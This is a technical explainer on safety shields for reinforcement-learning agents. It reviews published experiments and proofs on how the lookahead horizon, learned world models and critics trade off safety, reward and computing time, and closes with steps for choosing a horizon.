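The agent's preferences also become a poor guide to the search order, because its preferred path has just failed. The shield can still go through the possible first actions in the agent's order, but try the most cautious continuations of each one first. In the grid robot's first decision, this finds the safe path (hold, brake, brake) in 3 steps instead of 9. Ruling out acceleration still takes 7 steps in any order.

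## What happens to safety and reward when the horizon is lengthened?

A longer horizon makes an agent safer if it lets the shield detect a danger while the agent can still avoid it. In published experiments, extending the horizon steadily reduced some violations, eliminated others at one particular length and left many unchanged. Reward also fell where violations fell most.

### Atari games at a horizon of 5

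Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues tested their shield at a horizon of 5 on 43 safety properties of Atari games, using two trained agents, DQN and IQN. Both are neural networks that estimate how much each action will add to the score. Each agent played every game from 30 starting states, which differed in how many frames passed before the agent took control. The games are deterministic after the start, so 30 runs cover everything the agent does from these states. A run counted as safe if it never reached an unsafe state.

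With the shield, both agents satisfied every shallow property. A property is shallow if the agent can still prevent a violation within the last 10 frames before it would occur. A horizon of 3 was enough for the simple properties. These results rest on few cases, because the seven agents tested without a shield violated only three shallow properties between them. All seven violated one of these, overheating in Assault.

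Many other properties didn't improve. With or without the shield, DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and IQN violated 21. In Bowling, a shield with a horizon of 5 detects a miss only after the ball has been rolling for hundreds of frames. By then every action fails the check, so the shield lets the agent carry on as before. Even a horizon of 100 would be too short, and an exhaustive search to that depth could involve more than 10^125 paths.

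A single violation makes a whole run unsafe, so the count of safe runs can hide smaller improvements. If a shield prevented nine out of ten lost lives in every run, the property "don't lose a life" would still score 0%. The figures of 26 and 21 therefore mean that no run became free of violations, though runs may still have had fewer of them.

The shield also helped with some difficult properties that the agent already satisfied in most runs. An agent this good seldom gets into serious trouble, so its remaining mistakes are probably last-moment ones that a short search can catch.

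Adding the shield raised rewards only marginally, even though unshielded agents with more safe runs also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues suggest that training may not have removed the violations because the agents had little to gain from avoiding them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* reports that longer horizons improved both safety and reward, with the biggest gain when the horizon went from one step to two.

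### Five small environments at horizons from 6 to 200

Brorholt and colleagues tested ten horizons in five environments with 202 to 2,000 states, and repeated the training 100 times for each setting. They computed every shield in advance for the whole environment, so a long horizon never delayed a decision. Their results therefore show the effect of looking further ahead without the effect of delay.

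The shields accepted a risk of up to 5% within the horizon. If no action met this limit, they allowed every action within one percentage point of the safest. The environments were:

- **Gravity.** The agent earns reward at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, which can drag it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early through either of two exits.
- **Crossroads.** The agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One is safe. The other pays more, but the agent may slip into an unsafe state along the way.
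- **Aircraft.** The agent has to keep its height different from that of a passing plane, which climbs and descends at random.
- **Antlion.** An ant has to get around a predator to reach a goal, and may slip towards the predator.
- **Sinkholes.** The agent heads for goals of different value among holes, and may slip in a random direction.

Each cell in the table gives the average reward of the final policy, followed by the probability that an episode is unsafe.

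| Horizon | Gravity | Crossroads | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61, 47.1% | 9.57, 40.1% | 14.50, 8.2% | 6.42, 3.1% | 48.50, 3.3% |
| 12 | 23.16, 33.3% | 9.57, 40.1% | 14.78, 8.2% | 5.90, 3.8% | 54.81, 3.4% |
| 25 | 22.16, 21.5% | 9.57, 40.1% | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.71, 4.2% | 56.31, 3.7% |
| 50 | 19.36, 13.2% | 9.57, 40.1% | 14.89, 8.3% | 4.67, 4.9% | 57.12, 3.4% |
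| 75 | 13.55, 6.9% | 9.57, 40.1% | 14.89, 8.3% | 4.39, 4.4% | 56.35, 3.7% |
| 100 | 8.27, 4.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.27, 4.4% | 57.05, 3.7% |
| 125 | 5.21, 2.7% | 5.12, 0.0% | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.37, 4.0% | 57.09, 3.7% |
| 150 | 3.81, 2.5% | 5.12, 0.0% | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.14, 3.6% | 57.07, 3.9% |
| 175 | 2.90, 2.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.42, 3.6% | 57.19, 3.7% |
| 200 | 1.24, 1.5% | 5.12, 0.0% | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.33, 3.1% | 57.18, 3.6% |

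These figures describe the policy after training. During training, one step in twenty was a random action that the shield didn't check, so the agents could have accidents at any horizon.

In gravity, every extension of the horizon made the agent safer but lowered its reward. The reward lost per percentage point of safety also rose. Going from 6 steps to 25 cut unsafe episodes by 25.6 percentage points and lowered reward by 2.45, or about 0.1 per point. Going from 100 to 200 cut them by only 2.5 points and lowered reward by 7.03, or about 2.8 per point. The agent already met the 5% limit at a horizon of 100, so a designer who only needed to meet that limit would not benefit from extending the horizon to 200.

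About half of the reward lost with the learned shield at a horizon of 100 came from uncertainty about the model, because the shield used the worst case within the range of its estimated probabilities. Unshielded agents earned a reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of their episodes were unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues also built a shield from the true probabilities, which gave a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The learned shield gave 8.27 with 4.0% unsafe.

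The shield's update frequency mattered about as much as its horizon. In gravity, with the horizon fixed at 100, updating the shield every 250 episodes gave a reward of −2.32 and no unsafe episodes. Updating it every 2,000 episodes gave a reward of 12.92, with 8.2% of episodes unsafe.

Aircraft episodes end after 20 steps, so horizons of 25 and above give identical results. The agents exceeded the 5% limit at every horizon. The other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, and a longer horizon doesn't supply that data. The shield mostly found no action within the limit and used its fallback. It also had more data on the states the agent visited often, which made them look safer than the rest. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the shield could then hold the agent to an imperfect early route even if a safer one existed.

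In antlion and sinkholes, the share of unsafe episodes stayed between 3% and 5% with no clear trend. Reward in sinkholes rose from 48.50 at a horizon of 6 to about 57 at 50. Brorholt and colleagues don't explain this rise. They compare averages without giving the spread between repetitions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Why did crossroads change only at 100 steps?

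With a horizon of up to 75 steps, shielded agents in crossroads still took the risky road and had the same reward and risk as unshielded agents. At 100 steps, the shield blocked that road, which removed all the risk and almost half the reward.

The agent's only real choice in this environment comes at the start. Once it is on the risky road, it cannot leave, so the shield can prevent an accident only by blocking the road up to 100 steps before the accident would happen. If the horizon covers only part of the road, the shield misses the risk on the rest.

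That explains why a horizon can be too short, but not why 75 steps were too few. Brorholt and colleagues note that the agents preferred the risky road at horizons up to 75, but don't explain why the change falls where it does. A constant risk would have to be about 0.51% per step to reach 40.1% over 100 steps. The total would pass 5% after 11 steps, so a shield with a horizon of 12 would already have blocked the road. Cautious estimates would have made it block the road even sooner.

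The results make more sense if most of the risk lies near the end of the road. If the first 75 steps stay within the 5% limit, the remaining 25 would have to carry a risk of about 37%. This fits the environment's purpose, which is to illustrate deferred risk, but its published description doesn't include how the risk varies along the road.

### How can a longer horizon make a shield worse?

With a correct model and yes-or-no safety labels, a longer horizon blocks additional actions only if they lead to dead ends. A shield that works with probabilities can also block more actions because small, unavoidable risks add up.

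With an unavoidable risk of 0.1% per step, for example, a shield with a 5% limit rejects every action once the horizon reaches 52.

When the horizon is so long that no action meets the risk limit, the shield's behaviour depends on its fallback. Suppose the agent can also take a shortcut that adds a one-time risk of 1%. With the 5% limit, the shield allows the shortcut at horizons up to 41 and blocks it from 42 to 51. From 52 onwards no action meets the limit, and the fallback used by Brorholt and colleagues allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. The shortcut's total risk is less than one point above the lowest, so the shield allows it again.

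A relative threshold, like the one Jansen and colleagues use, avoids rejecting every action, but as the unavoidable risk grows, it eventually stops separating the two actions. With the strictness δ at 0.7, the shield blocks the shortcut at horizons up to 23 and allows it from 24 onward.

| Horizon | Risk of the safest action | Risk of the shortcut | 5% limit with fallback | Relative threshold, δ = 0.7 |
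|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00% | 1.99% | allows the shortcut | blocks it |
| 45 | 4.40% | 5.36% | blocks it | allows it |
| 100 | 9.52% | 10.43% | allows it, through the fallback | allows it |

The difference between the two risks falls only slightly, from 0.99 percentage points at a horizon of 10 to 0.90 at 100. A shield that compares this difference with a fixed margin is therefore much less sensitive to the horizon in this example, though the designer still has to choose the margin.

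The model's prediction errors also grow with the horizon. If the robot that brakes from 2 m/s slows by only 0.9 m/s², but the model uses 1 m/s², the robot will be 0.8 cm further along than predicted after four braking steps and 20 cm further along after 20, because the error grows with the square of the time.

For the robot, a horizon of 21 is still much safer than a horizon of 5, even though it needs a larger safety margin. With the wrong model and a horizon of 21, the shield can let the robot continue at full speed until it is 2 metres from the wall, and the robot then hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s. With a horizon of 5, the shield can let it continue until it is 0.72 metres away, and it hits the wall at 1.64 m/s.

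The balance between safety and reward can shift when the shield learns its model from data and assumes the worst case at every step. If the agent has taken an action *n* times without an accident, the risk per attempt could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To keep the estimated total risk below 5%, the shield needs about 580 accident-free trials of each action on a 10-step path, and about 5,800 on a 100-step path. Until it has that much data, a longer horizon makes it block actions that are in fact safe enough.

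Two other studies support the same conclusion. Goodall and Belardinelli estimate the risk beyond the simulated steps partly to avoid accumulating errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) found a horizon of 25 more consistent than 1 or 50.

### Why can no horizon limit the total risk?

Looking further ahead doesn't stop separately approved risks from adding up over a run. In an example by Heck and colleagues, the agent passes three points in a row. At each of the first two, it can move on safely or take an action that carries an additional 10% risk of disaster. At the third, it faces an unavoidable 10% risk.

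Suppose the shield allows any action whose lowest achievable risk is at most 20%.

1. At the first point, the risky action leads to a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if the agent makes the safest choice afterwards. The shield allows it.
2. At the second point, the same calculation again gives 0.19, and the shield allows the risky action again.
3. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

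A horizon of 3 already covers the whole route, so a longer one can't help.

Heck and colleagues describe a shield that tracks the risk already taken. The safest policy has a risk of 0.1, so under a limit of 0.2 the agent may add up to 0.1. The first risky action adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, where 0.9 is the probability of reaching that point. Together they would add 0.171, which exceeds the 0.1 allowed, so the shield blocks the second action and the total risk stays at 0.19.

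Keeping count works here because each decision follows from the one before. It fails when chance determines which situation the agent faces, as in the counterexample where the agent is equally likely to reach either of two places, left or right. Each place offers a fatal action and a safe one, and the limit on total risk is 0.5.

| Where the policy takes the fatal action | Total risk | Within the limit? |
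|---|---|---|
| Left only | 0.5 | yes |
| Right only | 0.5 | yes |
| Both | 1 | no |

Suppose the agent arrives on the left and proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the left-only policy, which respects the limit. If the shield allows the action, it has to block the fatal action on the right, because otherwise a policy could take the fatal action on both sides, which is certain to end in disaster. But blocking it on the right interferes with the right-only policy, which also respects the limit.

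The shield in this example already uses the true probabilities and a horizon that covers the rest of the run, so neither a better model nor a longer horizon would resolve the conflict.

Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 5%, suppose the run ends in disaster immediately with probability 0.025, reaches the left-or-right choice with probability 0.05, and otherwise ends safely. The total risk is then within 5% exactly when the risk in the left-or-right part is at most 0.5, so the same conflict arises. The conflict disappears only if the limit is 0, because a classical shield can then block every action that adds any risk without interfering with a risk-free policy.

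A designer therefore has to decide which property to give up. Heck and colleagues describe three kinds of shield:

- **An optimistic shield** assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices in the situations that didn't arise. It never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but in the left-or-right example it allows both fatal actions, for a total risk of 1.
- **A pessimistic shield** assumes that the agent would have made the most dangerous choices there. It always enforces the limit, but it blocks both fatal actions.
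- **A saturated shield** enforces the limit and allows as much as it can without breaking it. It could allow the fatal action on the left only, or on the right only. It could also divide the permission, for instance by allowing a policy to choose the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right.

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield in practice by starting with one that allows only the safest actions. After each run, they add the choices the agent proposed, provided that the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order of additions matters because an early one can use up the allowed risk that a more useful one would need.

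The shield has to wait until the end of a run to update. If it updated at every step, it would start allowing the fatal action on the left in runs that went left and the one on the right in runs that went right. Each version of the shield would stay within the limit by itself, but together they would allow a policy that took both fatal actions.

The choice of shield made a large difference in some tests. In a power-management model with a 1% risk limit, a shield that compared each action's risk with the safest action's risk allowed every action, and the agent reached a bad state in 47.9% of runs. A shield built up from the agent's earlier runs kept the risk to about 1.0% while allowing 79.0% of the agent's choices. A classical shield, which tolerated no avoidable risk, allowed 77.1%. In a small corridor with slippery cells and a 10% risk limit, the classical shield allowed 2.0% of the agent's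 choices, while the one built up from earlier runs allowed 20.4%.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also guarantees an overall probability of staying safe, including during training. Its method requires the designer to know the safety-relevant part of the model. The guarantee does not contradict the impossibility result, because the shield may block some policies that would have stayed within the limit.

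### When the horizon serves reward

If a shield's safety guarantee doesn't depend on its horizon, a longer horizon can help the agent choose between safe actions. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) only lets the agent enter states from which a fallback controller can keep it safe. It replaces any action that would lead outside these states, so the agent stays safe however far the shield looks ahead.

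Their agent uses Dyna-Q, a method that learns a table of action values from both real and simulated experience. The lookahead *N* counts the steps after the proposed action, so *N* = 0 corresponds to a horizon of 1. At each step, the shield checks whether the agent's policy stays safe over these steps. If it does, the agent follows its policy. Otherwise, the shield does the following:

1. It copies the action values for all states within *N* + 1 steps.
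2. It simulates moves in this area, replacing every unsafe action with a safe one, and updates the copied values with the results.
3. It picks an action using the new values, with an occasional random choice to help the agent escape from loops.
4. It checks this action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

The agent learns the value of each route with the shield's interventions included. At the next step, the shield checks the original policy again and, if the policy fails, makes a new copy of the original values.

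Jin and colleagues trained the agent on a small grid and then placed obstacles across the route it had learned. Without a shield, the agent hit an obstacle. With a simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with a stop, the agent stood in front of the obstacles indefinitely. With *N* = 0, it moved in a loop and was still stuck after 30 steps. With *N* = 1, it found a new shortest route.

In a second test, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the computing time per step and the average path length over several starting cells, where 1 is the shortest possible path.

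| Lookahead *N* | Obstacles: path length | Obstacles: time | Gate: path length | Gate: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never arrived | – | 1.073 | 0.86 s |
| 1 | 1.062 | 1.15 s | 1.058 | 0.94 s |
| 2 | 1.046 | 1.76 s | 1.050 | 0.97 s |

In the obstacle test, the agent needed the first extra step of lookahead to reach the goal. The second extra step shortened the path by only about 1.5% and took 53% more computing time. In the gate test, the simple stopping shield did best, with a path length of exactly 1, because waiting at the gate happened to be the right choice. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been quicker.

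*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a planner that adds up the rewards within its horizon and estimates the value of what follows. A horizon of 5 gave much higher reward than a horizon of 1, and the shield intervened less often. With a horizon of 9, the agent learned faster than with 5 but ended at the same level.

Jin and colleagues show that their method can find the best safe route if the model is complete, the obstacles stay still and the lookahead covers every state the agent can reach. Planning is harder when obstacles move. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of a 7 × 7 grid. A shield that ruled out all 25 would leave the agent little room to move. A search that lets the agent respond to each move of the obstacle would block less,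 but it would have to examine every combination of agent and obstacle moves.

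## Can a learned prediction replace the deepest part of the search?

A learned prediction can help a shield detect dangers deeper than a search can reach, but it can't prove that an action is safe. Published methods use learned predictions to simulate the environment, to estimate the value of the state where a plan ends, or to replace the search altogether.

### Rollouts in a learned world model

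A world model is a neural network that learns from an agent's experience to predict what will happen next. It compresses each camera image or game screen into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action will change that state. The agent can then test sequences of actions without a simulator.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduces latent shielding, which builds a shield on such a model and adds a network that classifies latent states as safe or unsafe. The designer has to label the states the agent visits but doesn't have to describe how the environment works.

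The shield receives the current latent state and the agent's proposed action, and returns an action as follows:

1. It simulates a fixed number of futures. Each starts with the proposed action and then follows the agent's own policy to the horizon, with a little random noise.
2. It counts a future as unsafe if the classifier labels any state in it unsafe.
3. If the share of unsafe futures is within a set limit, the agent takes its proposed action.
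4. Otherwise, the shield tries the other actions until it finds a safe future. If it finds none, the agent acts at random.

The shield doesn't search continuations that the agent is unlikely to choose, so it can use a longer horizon than an exhaustive search. The noise makes it check a slightly wider range of futures.

If the untrained classifier labels every state unsafe, the shield stops the agent from exploring, and the agent never collects the experience that would correct the classifier. He et al. therefore leave the shield off until the classifier's training error plateaus, so the agent has no protection when it has learned least. They report fewer violations during training, and their test results are comparable to those of shields with an explicit model, but their method gives no formal guarantee.

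### Scoring the end of each rollout

Longer rollouts let model errors accumulate. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, kept the rollouts short and added a safety critic, a network that estimates the cost of future violations if the agent follows its current policy from a given state. In their example of the conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid, the critic can learn that the belt leads to a violation, so a robot that looks only two squares ahead can still avoid it. But the critic first needs data that show what happens at the end of the belt.

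Goodall and Belardinelli developed the method further in the same year as approximate model-based shielding. Their world model predicts a cost of 0 for a safe state and 10 for a violation, with values in between when it is unsure. They also train a backup policy that minimises this cost and ignores reward. With the settings from their Atari experiments, the shield works as follows:

1. It simulates 512 futures of 15 steps. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the agent's policy.
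2. It adds up the predicted costs in each future, discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step.
3. It adds the critic's estimate for the last state. There are two critics, and the shield uses the lower estimate because overestimates would make it too cautious.
4. It counts the future as safe if the total is below 10 × 0.997^29, or about 9.17. This is the discounted cost of a violation at step 30.
5. It allows the action if at least 99% of the futures are safe, which means 507 of the 512. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

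The discount extends the lookahead from 15 steps to 30. The shield classifies a future as unsafe if a violation is certain at step 20, where its discounted cost is 9.45, but not if the violation is certain at step 40, where its discounted cost is 8.89.

This works less well when the danger is uncertain, because the critic estimates an average cost. If the agent has a 50% chance of crashing soon after the last simulated state, an accurate critic gives that state a value of about 5, and the shield counts the future as safe. When a future is safe for the first 15 steps, the shield rejects it only if a later crash is more than 90% likely. The critic can therefore help the shield avoid a nearly certain disaster such as the conveyor belt, but the shield may still accept a substantial risk beyond step 15.

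### How many rollouts are enough?

The share of safe futures is an estimate of the true probability of staying safe under the agent's policy. If the shield could sample from the real environment, the estimate would be within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, as long as the number of samples *m* satisfied

*m* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Goodall and Belardinelli use ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, which gives 328 samples. This sample count doesn't depend on the horizon or the number of actions or states.

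For a learned model, their bound is four times as large:

*m* ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

This gives 1,309 samples. In the proof, half of the permitted error covers the model's mistakes, which leaves half for sampling error, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples.

Goodall and Belardinelli used 512 samples. They cite a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety, but they don't write it out. The standard one-sided version of the same inequality would require 1,138 samples.

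The bound for a learned model also requires the model to be accurate in every state. For a horizon of *h* steps, the probability it gives to any set of next states may be wrong by at most ε/*h* at each step, which is 0.003 for 30 steps. This condition appears too loose by a factor of two. If the real risk is 0.003 per step and the model predicts none, the model underestimates the risk over 30 steps by about 0.086, but the proof allows an error of only 0.045. Limiting the error per step to ε/(2*h*) would solve this.

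Goodall and Belardinelli also bound the number of visits an agent needs to reach such accuracy if it learns probabilities by counting outcomes. In a grid with four possible next states and a deterministic policy, an error of at most 0.003 with 99% confidence takes about 11.9 million visits to a single state. Their Atari agents took only 10 million steps in total. The bounds help a designer choose the number of rollouts, but they don't certify a shield whose model has learned from a realistic amount of data.

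The shield's threshold also has to allow for estimation error. In the Atari experiments, the target was a 90% probability of staying safe, and the shield required an estimate of 99%. If the estimate is within 0.09 of the truth, every action the shield allows meets the target, but the shield also blocks some actions that meet it. A threshold of 81% would allow every action that meets the target, along with some that don't. Goodall and Belardinelli describe both options and choose the stricter one.

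### What did the Atari experiments find?

The 2023 experiments compared three versions of DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains inside it. One had no protection, one learned with a penalty for violations, and one had the shield. Each step lasted four frames, so the 15-step rollouts covered one second of play. The table gives the number of violations during training and the best episode score.

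| Game | Violations, unprotected | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, unprotected | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

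The shield cut violations by 97% in Kung-Fu Master but by only 21% in Enduro, where two unshielded agents of other types had fewer violations than the shielded one. Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent only once per game, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even the agent with the best result in the table had more than 10,000 violations, partly because it had to learn the model, the critics and the backup policy from scratch.

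The experiments don't show how much the critic contributed, because the shielded agent also had rollouts and a backup policy. The horizon was the same throughout. Goodall and Belardinelli considered Giacobbe and Kroening's exact search too unwieldy to use during training, so they didn't compare their method with it.

### A planner with a learned value for its last state

A shield that relies on a fixed backup policy, such as braking to a stop, keeps the agent safe but can leave it stuck in front of an obstacle. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues address this in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* by adding a planner:

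1. The shield simulates the agent's proposed action and checks whether the backup policy could recover from the next state. If so, the agent goes ahead.
2. Otherwise, the planner searches for sequences of actions in which every state passes the same check.
3. It scores each sequence by the rewards along the way plus a learned estimate of the reward that will follow.
4. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence. If the planner finds no sequence, the backup policy acts.

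With a planning depth of *h*, the score is

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γ^(*h*−1) *r*ₕ₋₁ + γ^*h* *Q*(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ)

where *r* is the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor and *Q* is the learned estimate. During training, the agent receives a penalty for proposing an action that fails the check, and it learns from the planner's replacement.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the planner's recovery regret falls exponentially with its depth *h*. This regret is the average future reward the agent loses because the shield's replacement action isn't the best one available. If *Q* is never wrong by more than *B*, the planner can overrate its own plan by at most *B*γ^*h* and underrate the best plan by the same amount. With enough search, the regret is therefore at most 2*B*γ^*h*.

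Exponential decline can still be slow. If γ = 0.99 and *B* = 10, the limit on the loss is 19.0 at a depth of 5 and 18.1 at a depth of 10, and halving it takes 69 more steps of lookahead. If γ = 0.9, halving it takes only 7.

The regret result concerns reward. Safety comes from the recovery check, which needs a perfect, deterministic model. With such a model, a poor estimate of *Q* can send the agent on a detour but not into a collision. Early in training, agents with poor estimates passed one gate in a rotating wall and then got stuck at the next.

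In eight tests with moving obstacles, the shield with the planner intervened an average of about 21 times per episode, compared with 90 for the same kind of shield without it. In one test with two thick rotating walls, the planner raised the average reward from −0.9 to 13.0.

These tests used a planning depth of 5. With 10 actions considered at each state, a full search to that depth would cover 111,110 states, but the planner explored only 1,000 of the most promising. It still took an average of 0.4 s per step in unoptimised Python.

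### Moving the horizon into training

A shield can also learn in advance which situations usually lead to failure within the horizon, so it doesn't have to simulate any futures at run time. Ju, Peters and Arenz describe such a shield for a walking robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They train its critic as follows:

1. They run the robot in simulation with random disturbances and record what happens.
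2. They label each moment safe if the robot stays up for the next *H* steps, and unsafe if it falls.
3. They train five networks to predict these labels from the robot's state and action. A fall counts for less the further away it is, by a factor of 0.95 per step, because its connection to the current state is less certain.
4. They store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of the training examples from the unsafe set. Otherwise, as the robot improved and fell less often, the networks would gradually forget what a fall looks like.

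At run time, the shield combines the five predictions for the robot's state and proposed action, giving most weight to the pessimistic ones. It then limits how quickly the safety score may fall. With the published settings, the score may fall at most halfway to 0.5 in one step, so after a score of 0.9 the next one must be at least 0.7.

If the proposed action would break this rule, the shield makes the smallest change that it expects to fix the problem. It approximates the effect of the action on the score as a straight line, which gives a formula for the new action:

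*u*′ = *u* + *g* × max(*c* − *g*·*u*, 0) / (‖*g*‖² + σ²/λ)

Here *u* is the proposed action, *g* is the direction that raises the score fastest, and *c* is the value that *g*·*u* has to reach. σ measures how much the five networks disagree, and λ is a constant. The calculation takes the same time whatever the horizon *H*, because *H* affects only the training labels.

The formula makes a smaller correction when the networks disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. The published value of λ is 1,000, so the effect is small unless the action has little influence on the predicted score. The straight-line approximation also becomes less accurate as the correction grows.

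Ju and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. At 50 steps a second, these horizons last 0.02, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second. They trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with noisy actions or stronger pushes, and repeated the training five times.

The robot was more robust with the shield than without it at every horizon. With *H* = 1, the shield often reacted too late to strong disturbances. With *H* = 50, it could become too conservative, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. A horizon of 25 was the most consistent, with the best or nearly the best success rate in most conditions. But the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it isn't clear which horizon the other experiments used.

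Ju and colleagues attribute the problems at *H* = 50 to noisier labels and overfitting. For example, a robot may be walking steadily, then fall 40 steps later because of a random push. The earlier state gets a safe label with a horizon of 25 but an unsafe one with a horizon of 50, even though nothing was wrong with it.

A learned critic can become less accurate as its horizon grows, unlike an exact search with a correct model and yes-or-no labels. The best horizon for a critic can therefore be shorter than the depth of the deepest dead end.

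### Can a rough long estimate beat an exact short search?

A search with a correct model finds every violation that is unavoidable within its horizon, however rare the situation. A learned estimate can be wrong even about the next step, and it is most likely to be wrong in states that the agent has rarely visited. Training reduces the average error over the collected data, and a state that makes up one example in a million barely affects that average.

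Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that their model may need to be accurate only in the states that matter for safety. But a successful shield keeps the agent away from many of those states, so the agent collects less new data about them. Keeping old failures in a separate store, as Ju and colleagues do, helps only with dangers the robot has already met.

The quadruped study gives some evidence of this problem. Its critic classified 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground, which it hadn't seen in training. These figures don't fit well with the reported overall accuracies of 62% and 58%, so the difference between the two surfaces is more informative than the exact rates.

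However, an exact short search can also make large errors. With a horizon of 5, the robot that brakes from 2 m/s can hit the wall at 1.6 m/s even with a perfect model. If a learned critic instead judges whether the robot has room to stop, and underestimates the 2-metre stopping distance by 10%, the robot hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s. The critic would have to underestimate the distance by 64% to allow a crash at 1.6 m/s.

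This comparison favours the critic because its error is moderate and consistent. If the robot meets a glass wall unlike anything in the critic's training data, the critic may predict no danger, and the robot could hit the glass at full speed. With an exact search whose model includes the wall, the robot would at least brake for the last four steps.

A designer with an accurate model can combine exact search with a learned critic. The shield searches the first few steps exactly and uses the critic only to evaluate the states at the end. If the critic wrongly approves a state, the guarantee from the short search still holds. If it wrongly rejects one, the agent may lose some reward. If it rejects every option, the shield can fall back on the result of the exact search.

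Researchers could compare the approaches fairly in an environment small enough for an offline computation to identify every dead end. They would test an exact search, rollouts with a critic, and a combination of the two, all with the same labels, fallback and computing time per decision. They would count the dead ends each method missed and the safe actions it blocked, separately for common and rare states, and repeat the training several times. Goodall and Belardinelli list experiments in such small environments as future work.

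## How can one choose a horizon for a particular system?

A designer should choose a horizon long enough for the shield to catch the dead ends that matter and short enough for it to finish its computation before its deadline. If no horizon does both, the designer should make the problem easier before settling for a horizon too short to catch all of those dead ends.

1. Estimate the horizon that covers the deepest dead end the agent can enter.
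2. Measure the longest horizon at which even the slowest decisions meet the deadline, on the computer that will run the shield.
3. If the first number is larger, shrink the search or limit what the agent can do, then repeat steps 1 and 2.
4. Test the chosen horizon in situations where the designer knows how deep the dead ends are.

Some shields don't need the first step. The fallback controller that Jin and colleagues use keeps the agent safe at any horizon, so a designer can choose the horizon based only on reward and computing time.

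### How far does the shield need to look?

If the agent has a manoeuvre that always brings it to a state where it will stay safe, the designer can set the horizon from the time this manoeuvre takes. The robot that brakes from 2 m/s needs a horizon of 21 steps. The designer should calculate the horizon for the worst conditions the robot will meet. On a wet floor that reduces its deceleration from 1 to 0.8 m/s², the robot takes 25 steps to stop and needs a horizon of 26.

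For agents that choose only at certain points, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two adjacent decision states. In their small example grid, the longest corridor takes four steps, so the horizon should be at least 5. With a shorter horizon, the shield could miss a collision near the end of a corridor that the agent can't leave. They offer this as a reference value, and it can be too low. If a corridor takes 12 steps and the shield must look 8 steps past the next crossing to detect that every exit is blocked, it needs a horizon of 20.

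The designer can use logs of past failures to find overlooked dead ends. For each violation, the designer goes back through the recorded states to the last one from which the agent could still have stayed safe. The next state is the dead end, and its depth plus one is the horizon that would have prevented the violation.

This depth is easy to underestimate because it depends on how long the agent could have delayed the violation, which can be longer than the violation actually took. Suppose a log records the robot driving into the wall at full speed, having passed its last chance to stop about 10 steps before the crash. If the robot had braked from that point, it would have taken up to 20 steps to reach the wall, so the shield needs a horizon of 21, rather than the 11 a designer might infer from the log.

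A designer can also solve a small version of the environment completely. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that does this for small grids, including one where the agent may slip into lava and one where an adversary chases it. The designer can then lengthen a bounded shield's horizon until the shield allows the same actions as the complete solution. This is worth repeating for several sizes because the required horizon may depend on the size. The grid robot's deepest dead end stays at 3 steps however long the corridor is, but in a maze the depth may grow with the length of the passages.

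Each of these methods can miss dead ends, so the designer should take the largest estimate. Logs contain only the dead ends that the agent has already entered, and a small grid may lack obstacles found in the full environment.

### How far can the shield look?

With three actions and a budget of 10,000 simulated steps, the robot's shield can search fully to a horizon of 8. For a real shield, the limit should be based on the slowest decisions, measured close to danger, and should leave time to read sensors and send commands.

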